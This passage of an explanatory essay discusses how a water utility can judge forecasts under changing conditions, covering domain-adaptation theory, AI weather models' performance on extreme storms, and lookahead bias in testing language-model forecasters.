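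Even someone who accepts that assumption has to say in what respect the future will resemble the past. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give conflicting forecasts for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, the utility's 60 years of records fit "inflow averages 100" and "inflow averages 100 until this year and 60 from next year" equally well.

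The second description mentions a date, which makes it seem artificial, but Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define green. Most people still prefer green, with good reason, but the record of emeralds doesn't provide that reason.

In 1996, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that if every possible relation between inputs and outcomes is weighted equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside their training data. This is one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. For example, if each year is either wet or dry, the three years after a 60-year record can turn out in eight ways. If all 63-year sequences are equally likely, those eight continuations are also equally likely, whatever the record contains. A model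 that expects dry spells to last and a model that expects them to end will therefore each be right half the time on average.

Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming that each year is a separate toss of a fair coin, which leaves nothing to learn from past years. River forecasters don't have to accept that assumption. They assume, for example, that climates usually change slowly and that water does not vanish. The theorem means that a model succeeds because of assumptions like these, so the utility has to examine them as well as how well the model fits past data.

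### A limit on the error, with one unknown term

If the change is limited, the error has a limit too. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied models that sort cases into two classes, such as a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. The utility might have a model that predicts whether a year will require restrictions on water use. Let S, the source, stand for the conditions in which it was trained and T, the target, for those in which the utility will use it. For any rule the training program could have chosen:

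error on T ≤ error on S + ½ × distance between S and T + λ

The error on S is the share of cases the model gets wrong under the old conditions. The utility can estimate it from recorded years that it held back from training.

The distance compares old and new inputs by how often two rules disagree about them. If two rules that the program could have chosen disagree about 5% of old winters and 25% of new ones, the gap is 0.2. The distance is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of rules, so here it is at least 0.4, which adds at least 0.2 to the limit. The gap matters because the old data offer few cases for choosing between two rules that now disagree often. Estimating the distance requires samples of old and new inputs but no outcomes, and the margin of error shrinks as the samples grow. Ben-David and colleagues measure a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old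 inputs from new ones, with better classification indicating a larger distance.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on S and T that any single rule could achieve. If no rule works well in both conditions, training on S alone is unlikely to produce a good one for T. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) interprets λ as a measure of mismatch in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which connects it to concept shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some outcomes from the target.

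Suppose a new law changes whether restrictions are needed in 30% of cases, while snowpack and the other inputs keep their old distribution. The distance between the old and new inputs is zero, so a check of the inputs would find no change. But any fixed rule must be wrong about each of those cases either before or after the law, so λ is at least 0.3. A model with a 5% error on the old cases will get between 25% and 35% of the new ones wrong.

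Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in the relation to be small in practice. That is a reasonable assumption for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but a much bolder one for water restrictions in 2050. The utility cannot even measure the distance for that year, because climate projections can only suggest what the inputs might be. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a high value does not mean that the model will fail.

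### Mechanisms that stay fixed

A forecast can stay accurate through a large change if it is based on something the change doesn't affect. Physical laws are the safest basis. The water reaching the reservoirs equals the rain and snow that fall on the catchment, minus what evaporates, what people take out, and any increase in what the soil, snow and groundwater hold. This will be as true in 2060 as it was in 1960. When farmers start taking 15 units, a model based on this equation can be corrected immediately by subtracting them, whereas the snowpack model can be corrected only after some bad years.

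But the sum needs figures for rainfall, evaporation and abstraction in 2060, which can be as hard to forecast as inflow. Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty in their work on concept drift. Using future values of the inputs would make the relation with the outcome more stable, but those values may be no easier to predict than the outcome. Their method therefore predicts only the parts of the inputs whose relation with the outcome has stayed the same throughout the data.

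Relations between people's decisions can also last, though nothing guarantees it. Wage inflation and price inflation in Britain both shifted many times between 1860 and 2014, but Hendry and Pretis find that almost all of these shifts cancel when one series is subtracted from the other. A forecaster of real wages could therefore have ignored most of the shifts in either series, though not the change in 1945.

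Researchers on causal and invariant models look for such relations systematically. They try to predict the outcome from a set of inputs whose relation to it stays the same when conditions change. The causes of an outcome are natural candidates. Its symptoms are riskier, because a symptom can change its meaning. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simplified disease that has two causes and two symptoms. Between the old population and the new one, the causes and one symptom shift, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. With shifts measured in standard deviations of the random variation in each variable, the expected squared errors of models trained on the old population are:

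| Inputs used | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The model that uses everything is the most accurate until the shift reaches about 1.2, because even an unreliable symptom carries information. Beyond that point it is less accurate than the model with the stable symptom, and its error grows without limit. A model that used only the causes would be safe at any shift, but would have three times the error if nothing changed.

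### What tests of these methods found

In tests on real data so far, models have predicted better when given all the available inputs. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several settings. For each task they picked out the causal inputs, those that influence the outcome. In every task, models with all the inputs were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the setting they were trained on and in a new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new setting. Recent methods designed to exploit causal relations did no better than ordinary training on the causal inputs.

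*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the supposedly causal inputs had changed their relation to the outcome, while some of the other inputs had stayed stable. If so, the tests are weak evidence about what happens when a mechanism really is fixed. They are still evidence against relying on the approach in a plan, because a planner has to decide in advance which mechanisms are fixed and could make the same mistake.

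Similarly, in image recognition, carefully tuned ordinary training outperformed many methods designed for new settings, according to earlier work cited in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) reviews cases in which invariance methods fail and adds that causal methods generally need stronger assumptions. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), however, a causally informed model outperformed established invariance methods in most comparisons, though its best version used all the variables, not only the direct causes.

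Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ordinary training. Using only stable inputs throws away information, as in the disease example, and the available data are usually not enough to identify the stable inputs. If the old data come from two populations that differ in only one of the causes, a standard test for invariance keeps that cause and drops the rest. The resulting model is not protected against shifts in any cause that was dropped.

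This second problem is severe for the utility. Its 60 years of data include wet and dry periods, so they may show which relations hold through a drought. But abstraction law did not change in that time, so the data cannot show which relations would hold if it did. Zhao and colleagues point out that most invariance methods also need data labelled by the conditions they came from, and time series rarely have such labels.

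A few observations from the new conditions can be enough to choose between candidate models if the models differ widely. Kostin and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain minimum, the number of observations needed to choose between two models is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between their errors. With far fewer, no method can choose reliably. Such observations can help with next year's forecast, but they come too late to help choose the size of the reservoir.

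The utility can still use the causal approach. Kostin and colleagues' example suggests using all the inputs when conditions will change little, as for next year's inflow, and relying on the water balance for 2060, when the shifts may be large. If the two methods give very different forecasts for 2060, the utility should find out which input causes the difference before using either forecast.

### Listing what the forecast relies on

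The planner starts by writing down everything that has to stay true for the forecast to hold, including facts so familiar that nobody put them in the model. For each item, the planner then asks what could change it before the planning horizon. Clements and Hendry name institutional, political, social, financial, legal and technological change as sources of breaks, and going through that list for every item takes little time. The utility would add climate and measurement. For the snowpack model, the start of the list might look like this:

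| The forecast relies on | What could change it | Kind of change | Where it would show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowpack staying near its past average | Milder winters | Covariate shift | Snow surveys |
| Each unit of snow bringing one unit of inflow | Hotter springs, a forest fire | Concept shift | Errors that vary with the snowpack |
| Nobody taking water upstream | A new law, a new crop | New variable, then a location shift | Licence applications |
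| The gauge measuring as it always has | A replacement gauge, a shifting river bed | Location shift in the data | Comparison with a second gauge |

A new way of measuring can disrupt a model, as it did with AIFS. This kind of change is easy to overlook because the river itself stays the same.

A demand forecast needs its own list of the conditions it relies on. One is that households respond to prices as they did before, which a new tariff may change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. The language model also needs a list, which might include the share of announced projects that get built and the reliability of its news sources.

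The planner can then rank the possible changes by their effect on the decision. If the proposed reservoir would be adequate with any mean inflow above 90 units, a change that removes 2 units matters little on its own, but one that removes 15 would make the reservoir inadequate. Small changes with the same cause belong together in the ranking because they can occur at the same time. For example, a hotter climate could reduce the snowpack, increase evaporation and lead farmers to ask for more water in the same decade.

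The AI adviser can search for cases the utility has never experienced. The planner can ask it for rivers where a relation like the snowpack one broke down, with the cause and size of the change, instead of asking whether the utility's own relation will hold. For each case, the planner either adds a row to the list or explains why the same thing could not happen here. The list will still be incomplete. Hendry has recorded 55 major events in British and world history, many of which people thought impossible until they happened.

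## Testing the model beyond the range of its data

The utility's list includes winters with less snow than any in its 60 years of records. The utility can test its model for such winters now by removing the winters with the least snow from the training data, retraining the model from scratch, and using it to forecast the years that followed those winters. If the model fails this test, it will probably also fail when conditions go beyond the full record.

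### Why a random split is not enough

If the utility runs the usual test and holds back 12 of its 60 years at random, there is an 80% chance that the driest year stays in the training data, so that no test year is drier than all the training years. If the driest year is among the test years, it will usually be the only one outside the training range, and the other 11 will largely determine the average score.

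Randomly splitting weather data can make the test too easy, because the atmosphere changes little from one hour to the next. If one hour of a storm is in the training data and the following hour is in the test data, the model is tested on nearly the same conditions it was trained on.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

The clearest experiment with removed extremes comes from *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. The researchers removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, this took out roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five grades of hurricane strength.

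This also removed a quarter of the data, which might itself harm a model. As a control, the researchers built another training set of the same size by removing moments at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting values, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The networks trained on all the data and the control networks forecast these storms fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated a problem.

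Average scores did not reveal the fault either, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker storms.

Other training sets left out the strong storms of a single ocean. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still had some skill in forecasting Category 5 storms there, and on 3 of 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had evidently learned from strong storms in other oceans. Winter storms outside the tropics stayed in every training set but did not help. Their pressures are often as low, but they get their energy in a different way and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. FourCastNet could therefore forecast strong storms in a new region with some skill if its training data included storms with the same mechanism elsewhere.

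This was one early model and one kind of event, and AI cyclone forecasts have since improved a great deal. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a system whose forecasts of storms from 2023 to 2025 had, on average, an advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the AI model FGN forecast the position of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based system, although the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. But nobody removed the strong storms from these models' training data, so their success does not answer Sun and colleagues' question.

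A storm can also follow a path unlike those in the training data. Pangu-Weather forecasts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the model did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Borrowing from other regions

In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The highest amount for that area in the AI weather models' training data was 33 mm. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

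Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider two explanations for how a model could forecast a record storm. It may extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it may apply what it learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many such storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

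To separate the two, the researchers capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 mm in the data for similar storms everywhere except around Dubai, then trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the large-scale winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

This is good evidence that GraphCast had relied on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data kept the storms but capped their rainfall. That taught the network that powerful storms bring only 30 mm, which could also have suppressed extrapolation. Sun and colleagues accept that a conclusive test would mean training from scratch without those storms, which they considered too expensive. They also found that GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm, although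 its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute part of this shortfall to a tendency of neural networks to smooth out small, intense features.

A utility benefits from training its model on data from many rivers, because a drought that would be new to its own catchment may have happened in a similar one. This helps more with estimating how large a drought could be than how often one will occur, and a plan needs both estimates. Frequency can be very uncertain. Sun and colleagues, for example, estimate that a day as wet as Dubai's comes about once in 154 years, but their 90% range runs from 38 to about 140,000 years.

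### The dispute over records

Record-breaking weather seems to offer a way to test a model beyond its data without retraining it. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2020 that broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, but HRES beat them on the records at almost every forecast horizon. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped.

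Two studies from October 2026 dispute this reading. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) points out that the AI models in the comparison give a single number, and that their training pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast looks too close to the average when it is checked only against cases that turned out extreme. Suppose the utility's snowpack model forecasts 88 units of inflow after a poor winter, and 88 is exactly the right average, with a standard deviation of 6 around it. In the cases where inflow turns out below 80, it averages about 77, so the forecast looks 11 units too high. In the cases where inflow turns out below 75, the forecast looks 15 units too high, even though it is still the correct average over all cases.

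To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared cases selected by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and HRES still performed better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking for temperature could reverse when they used a different reconstruction of the weather as the truth. The AI models' weakness in forecasting record winds was more persistent.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, which allows a fairer comparison with physics-based ensembles. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of the heat records of 2022 exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, while 9–17% exceeded every forecast from the AI model WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller in measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of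 records exceeded the whole physics-based ensemble and 50–52% exceeded the AI ensembles.

The four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested generally had a larger advantage on heat as the threshold rose further beyond the old record. But at the highest threshold, only 28 cases remained, and much of the gain came from giving less probability to extremes that did not happen. Results for wind were mixed.

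A forecaster preparing for next week's heatwave should therefore take AI ensembles seriously. But these studies do not settle whether the models extrapolate, because a local record may, as in Dubai, be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits, and suggest looking for them by removing extremes from the training data and retraining the models.

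### Where models have gone further

The best counter-example comes from Texas. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a model that takes the opening hours of a storm and generates many possible continuations. The researchers withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

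For Harvey, the researchers gave StormGen a single hour of rainfall data. The median of its 64 continuations was 268 mm over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, well above the reference figure of 168 mm, whereas FourCastNet had fallen short.

The researchers gave StormGen the opening rainfall and a setting that requested an extreme storm. FourCastNet had no such setting. The StormGen result shows that a model can simulate what an unseen extreme might look like when a user requests one, but it does not show that the model would have predicted that one was coming. StormGen is still useful for stress tests. Tsao and colleagues say that its storms tend to be too long and too wet, and that they need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain will fall.

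Other research studies tipping points, where a gradual change moves a system into a different kind of behaviour. Patel and Ott (2023) trained models on the behaviour of changing systems and tested whether the models could forecast states the systems had not yet visited. The models were surprisingly effective, but failed when they had to extrapolate too far. In those cases, combining the learned model with a scientific model, even an inaccurate one, could still give good results. *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems* (Köglmayr and Räth, 2023) also forecasts behaviour beyond a tipping point, using training data from before it.

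*Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (2022), a preprint by Patel and Ott, uses well-known mathematical systems as test cases, such as the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaos. The form of such equations stays the same while their parameters drift, so data from before the tipping point contain information about what lies beyond it. Data from a river basin may not contain such information if the law on water abstraction changes.

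Patel and Ott's remedy resembles one tried in weather forecasting. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a case in which Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale weather and a physics-based regional model calculated the local rain. For the North China floods of July 2023, this combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale weather. The utility could similarly combine its models, using the water balance for what must hold in any year and a fitted model for the rest.

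### Novelty in mathematics

AI systems have also produced mathematics that was not in their training data. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof establishes that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

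In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). According to a note on the algorithm by David Harvey (October 2026), experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, so a model that only repeated its training text would have repeated that belief.

A model trained on the past can therefore produce things the past did not contain. But mathematics has two advantages over planning. Its rules stay fixed, and a computer can check a proof before anyone relies on it. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a reliable checker will almost certainly find a correct one among 10,000 attempts. Without a checker, someone picking at random has one chance in a thousand. No one can check a forecast of the water law of 2050 before 2050, and producing more forecasts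 does not help to identify the right one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). A plan to 2060 includes both kinds of task. The adviser could write a simulation of the reservoir, and engineers could check that no water appears or vanishes in it. It could also propose ways for the supply to fail that nobody at the utility has considered, and the engineers could check whether each is physically possible. An AI that reasons from physical laws may do better at these tasks than a network fitted to past flows. But neither a proof nor a simulation can provide the figures for future rainfall and abstraction.

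### Testing the inflow model

The utility should choose which years to remove before it sees any results, and it should choose them by snowpack, not inflow. If it removed the years with the lowest inflow, even a perfect model would look biased, for the reason Van Velthoven and colleagues give. Suppose it removes the 12 winters with the least snow and trains the model on the other 48.

The test also needs a control to separate the effect of missing extremes from the effect of having less data. For each of the 12 winters with little snow, the control is another version of the model, trained without that winter and 11 ordinary ones chosen at random. This version also has 48 winters to learn from, but they include the other 11 with little snow.

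In the earlier example, snowpack has a standard deviation of 8 units, and each unit of snow adds one unit of inflow. The 12 removed winters would average about 11 units of snow below normal, so inflow after them should average about 89. A straight-line model should forecast this correctly, apart from random error. A model that forecasts from the most similar past winters can't forecast an inflow below about 93. Its forecasts would be 4 or 5 units too high on average, and about 12 too high after the winter with the least snow. The utility should therefore plot the errors against snowpack and check whether they grow as snowpack falls.

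With only twelve winters, the average error has a standard error of about 2.8 units, even for a straight-line model of the right form. The test would usually detect an average error of 8 units but miss one of 3. Records from similar rivers would add cases. The utility could also use a physics-based model of its catchment to simulate thousands of winters, hide those with the least snow, and repeat the test. Weather researchers can now generate extreme cases deliberately. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a much lower central pressure. Simulated cases are only as realistic as the simulator, so a model that passes the test on them may still make poor forecasts for the real river.

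| With all 12 winters removed | In the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts good | Forecasts good | The model can go somewhat beyond its data |
| Forecasts poor | Forecasts good | The model needs to have seen similar winters |
| Forecasts poor | Forecasts poor | The model lacks data or an important input |

A model that fails only when all 12 winters are missing is still usable within the range of its full record. Outside that range, the utility should rely on the water balance. FourCastNet failed without warning, so the utility should not expect a warning from its own model. The utility needs an automatic check that compares each new snow survey with the lowest in the record.

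A pass supports using the model modestly beyond the range of the record, provided that snow still turns into inflow in the same way. The test covers only the kind of conditions that the utility removed from the data. To learn about long droughts, the utility would have to remove a whole run of dry years, because a model can handle single dry years and still underestimate the effect of soil that has been drying out for five. It can't test for upstream abstraction this way, since no year in the record contains any. If the utility adjusts the model until it passes, the removed winters have in effect become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

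The utility cannot run this test on its language model because it has no way to remove descriptions of droughts from the training text and retrain the model.

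## Testing the model on past events it has not read about

The utility can still test its language model by asking about events that have already happened and scoring the answers straight away. For example, the utility might describe a river basin as it stood in January 2015 and ask how likely the local supplier was to restrict water use within two years. But the model's training text may include news reports of the restrictions, so a good score could come from memory.

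Lookahead bias is a falsely good test result that arises because the model had already seen information from after the forecast date. Suppose the adviser remembers the outcomes of a fifth of the questions and averages a Brier score of 0.01 on them. On the others it scores 0.20, which is its true skill. The test then reports:

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.162

A flat 50% answer scores 0.25, so the adviser seems to improve on it by 0.088 when the real improvement is 0.05. Comparisons between models also become unreliable. A newer model with the same skill but a later training cutoff might have memorized two-fifths of the outcomes and score 0.124. The utility might then pay for an upgrade that forecasts no better.

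Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 the transcript of video company Zoom's September 2019 call with investors and asked for the firm's risks in 2020. The answer included the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase the model could only have learned from text written after the call. Across many companies' calls from that autumn, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

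Most leaks are harder to spot, so Sarkar and Vafa also define the bias statistically. They split any outcome into the best forecast possible with the information available at the time and a remainder that nobody could have predicted. If a model's forecasts are correlated with that remainder, the model has used later information. The results of very close elections depend mostly on the remainder, yet a language model given only candidates' biographies picked the winners of US House races decided by 0.5% to 2% with 70–80% accuracy.

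### How later information gets in

Even if a model's training text does not reveal how an event turned out, a model that can search the web may find an article written after the event. Limiting the search to pages with early dates does not fully solve this, because publishers edit old pages. For example, a page about a reservoir may carry a 2014 date but include a paragraph added in 2017.

The choice of questions can also leak information about the outcomes. If the utility builds its test from droughts that people still talk about, an adviser that always predicts disaster will score well. *Hindcast*, the test that gave models old Reddit posts, started from 3,427 yes-or-no prediction markets, 83% of which had resolved to "no". It kept 216, with almost equal numbers of each answer. A forecaster who gave every question a 17% chance of "yes" would score about 0.14 on the full pool and a worse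 0.35 on the selected set.

Selection can affect the training text as well. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a model trained on old financial news about only the firms that survived. Every article predates the forecast, but the collection reflects which firms later failed.

### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 2023". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and the rest after them. If the instruction worked, the models would score about the same on both groups. It closed 48% of the gap between the two groups' scores.

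In the example above, closing 48% of the gap would raise the reported score from 0.162 to about 0.180, still below 0.20. The utility could not simply correct for the rest, because the effect depends on the subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars heavily.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This is strong evidence that memory rather than difficulty produced most of the difference.

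Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that contained no later facts 98.8% of the time, but their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 versus 0.067).

Better prompt wording helps somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose answers depended indirectly on a later event. With a plain instruction, three older models gave the answer that fit the earlier date 39–62% of the time. When the researchers had each model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, the rate rose to 59–70%. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, GPT-4o's rate fell from 51% to 25%.

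Removing names does not reliably prevent a model from recognising a past event. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from transcripts, a language model still identified 70% of the firms. An adviser could probably recognise a famous drought from the rainfall figures and crop names.

### Replaying evidence or waiting for answers

A second remedy is to replay dated evidence, so that the model can read only what existed at the forecast date. *Hindcast* uses an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, captured when people posted them, and its software checks the time of every item before releasing it to the model. This keeps out later edits and articles. Researchers can also compare the model's forecast with the market price at the same moment, which is a human forecast made without knowledge of the outcome.

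Sealing the archive does not stop a model from remembering outcomes from its training. *Hindcast* avoided this problem by using models trained before the events, so a utility that wants to test a current model needs questions about events after that model's training. *Hindcast* also used the known outcomes to select its questions, keeping only markets for which earlier posts strongly supported the side that turned out to be right. This probably inflates the scores of models that read the posts. The typical forecast was made 23 days before the market closed, so the results are weak evidence about long-range planning.

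The third remedy, using live questions, avoids nearly all of these problems. The utility writes questions about future events, records the adviser's answers and waits for the outcomes, as public forecasting tournaments do. The outcomes cannot leak because they have not happened yet. However, a forecast of demand in ten years takes ten years to score, and by then the utility will be using a different model.

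One compromise is to use events that happened after the training cutoff but before the test. Li and colleagues point out that there are few such events, because the best models tend to have the latest cutoffs. The cutoff a developer states can also be wrong. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the training text of one open model, OLMo-2, for documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The last ones dated from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. That error is harmless, but training text from after the stated cutoff would spoil the test, because the model could already have read about the events it was asked to predict.

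### Models trained only on old text

The fourth remedy is a time-locked model, a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. A modern model trained further on old books does not qualify, because later text has already shaped its parameters. For this reason, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a time-locked model of classical Chinese, excludes modern models that were further trained on old text.

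| Remedy | Stops memory? | Stops later search results and edits? | Stops biased choice of questions? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to forget | About half | No | No | Almost none |
| Replaying dated evidence | Only if the model predates the events | Yes | No | Building an archive |
| Live questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone fixes the questions in advance | Waiting |
| Time-locked model | Mostly | Only with a dated archive | No | Training a new and weaker model |

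Finance researchers have built series of these models, with one model for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers 2013 to 2024 with twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, and each round of training took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained ChronoGPT, a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, to follow instructions. When asked to complete a list of US presidents, the ChronoGPT versions got 67 of 83 names right from before their cutoffs and none from after.

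A clean cutoff leaves a model less capable. In head-to-head comparisons, a small modern chatbot trained on 31 times as much text beat ChronoGPT more than 80% of the time. He et al. therefore treat ChronoGPT's results as a lower limit on what a clean model could do. In a test of choosing shares from news headlines, ChronoGPT earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.95, against 1.76 for a modern model. So at least 54% of the modern model's apparent skill remains without leakage. The rest could come from leakage or from the modern model's greater ability.

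Larger point-in-time models narrow the performance gap with unrestricted models. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained yearly models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their best model averaged 58% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 49% for ChronoGPT and 69% for an unrestricted model of the same size. That 11-point gap is too large to support their conclusion that removing lookahead bias reduces performance very little.

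### Talkie and TypewriterLM

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with a much earlier cutoff. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The model is useful for studying long horizons because researchers can check its forecasts against the following 90 years of history.

The researchers also trained a second model with the same design on modern web text. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap on tests of knowledge. Poorly scanned text is part of the reason. In a controlled experiment, text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as the same text transcribed by people.

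Keeping later text out of the training data proved difficult. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms, but when talkie was asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when library records give the wrong date for a book, or when an old book includes an introduction or footnotes that editors added decades later. Modern chatbots also helped to train talkie to hold a conversation, which brought in more modern influence.

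TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and stricter training. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They taught it to answer questions using answers from old documents instead of answers written by a modern model. They then tested it on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025.

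Even so, some later facts got through, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that library records dated by the series' first year, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. In direct questioning, the versions of TypewriterLM and talkie showed knowledge of at most 0.9% of later events. The best version of TypewriterLM could still have read about many later events without being able to recall them, since it gave correct details and dates for just 6.2% of events from before its cutoff.

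Talkie still appears to be the largest of these historical models. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. But when *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presented a Polish historical model that October, the others it described were smaller than Talkie. They included TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

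### Surprise is not a forecast

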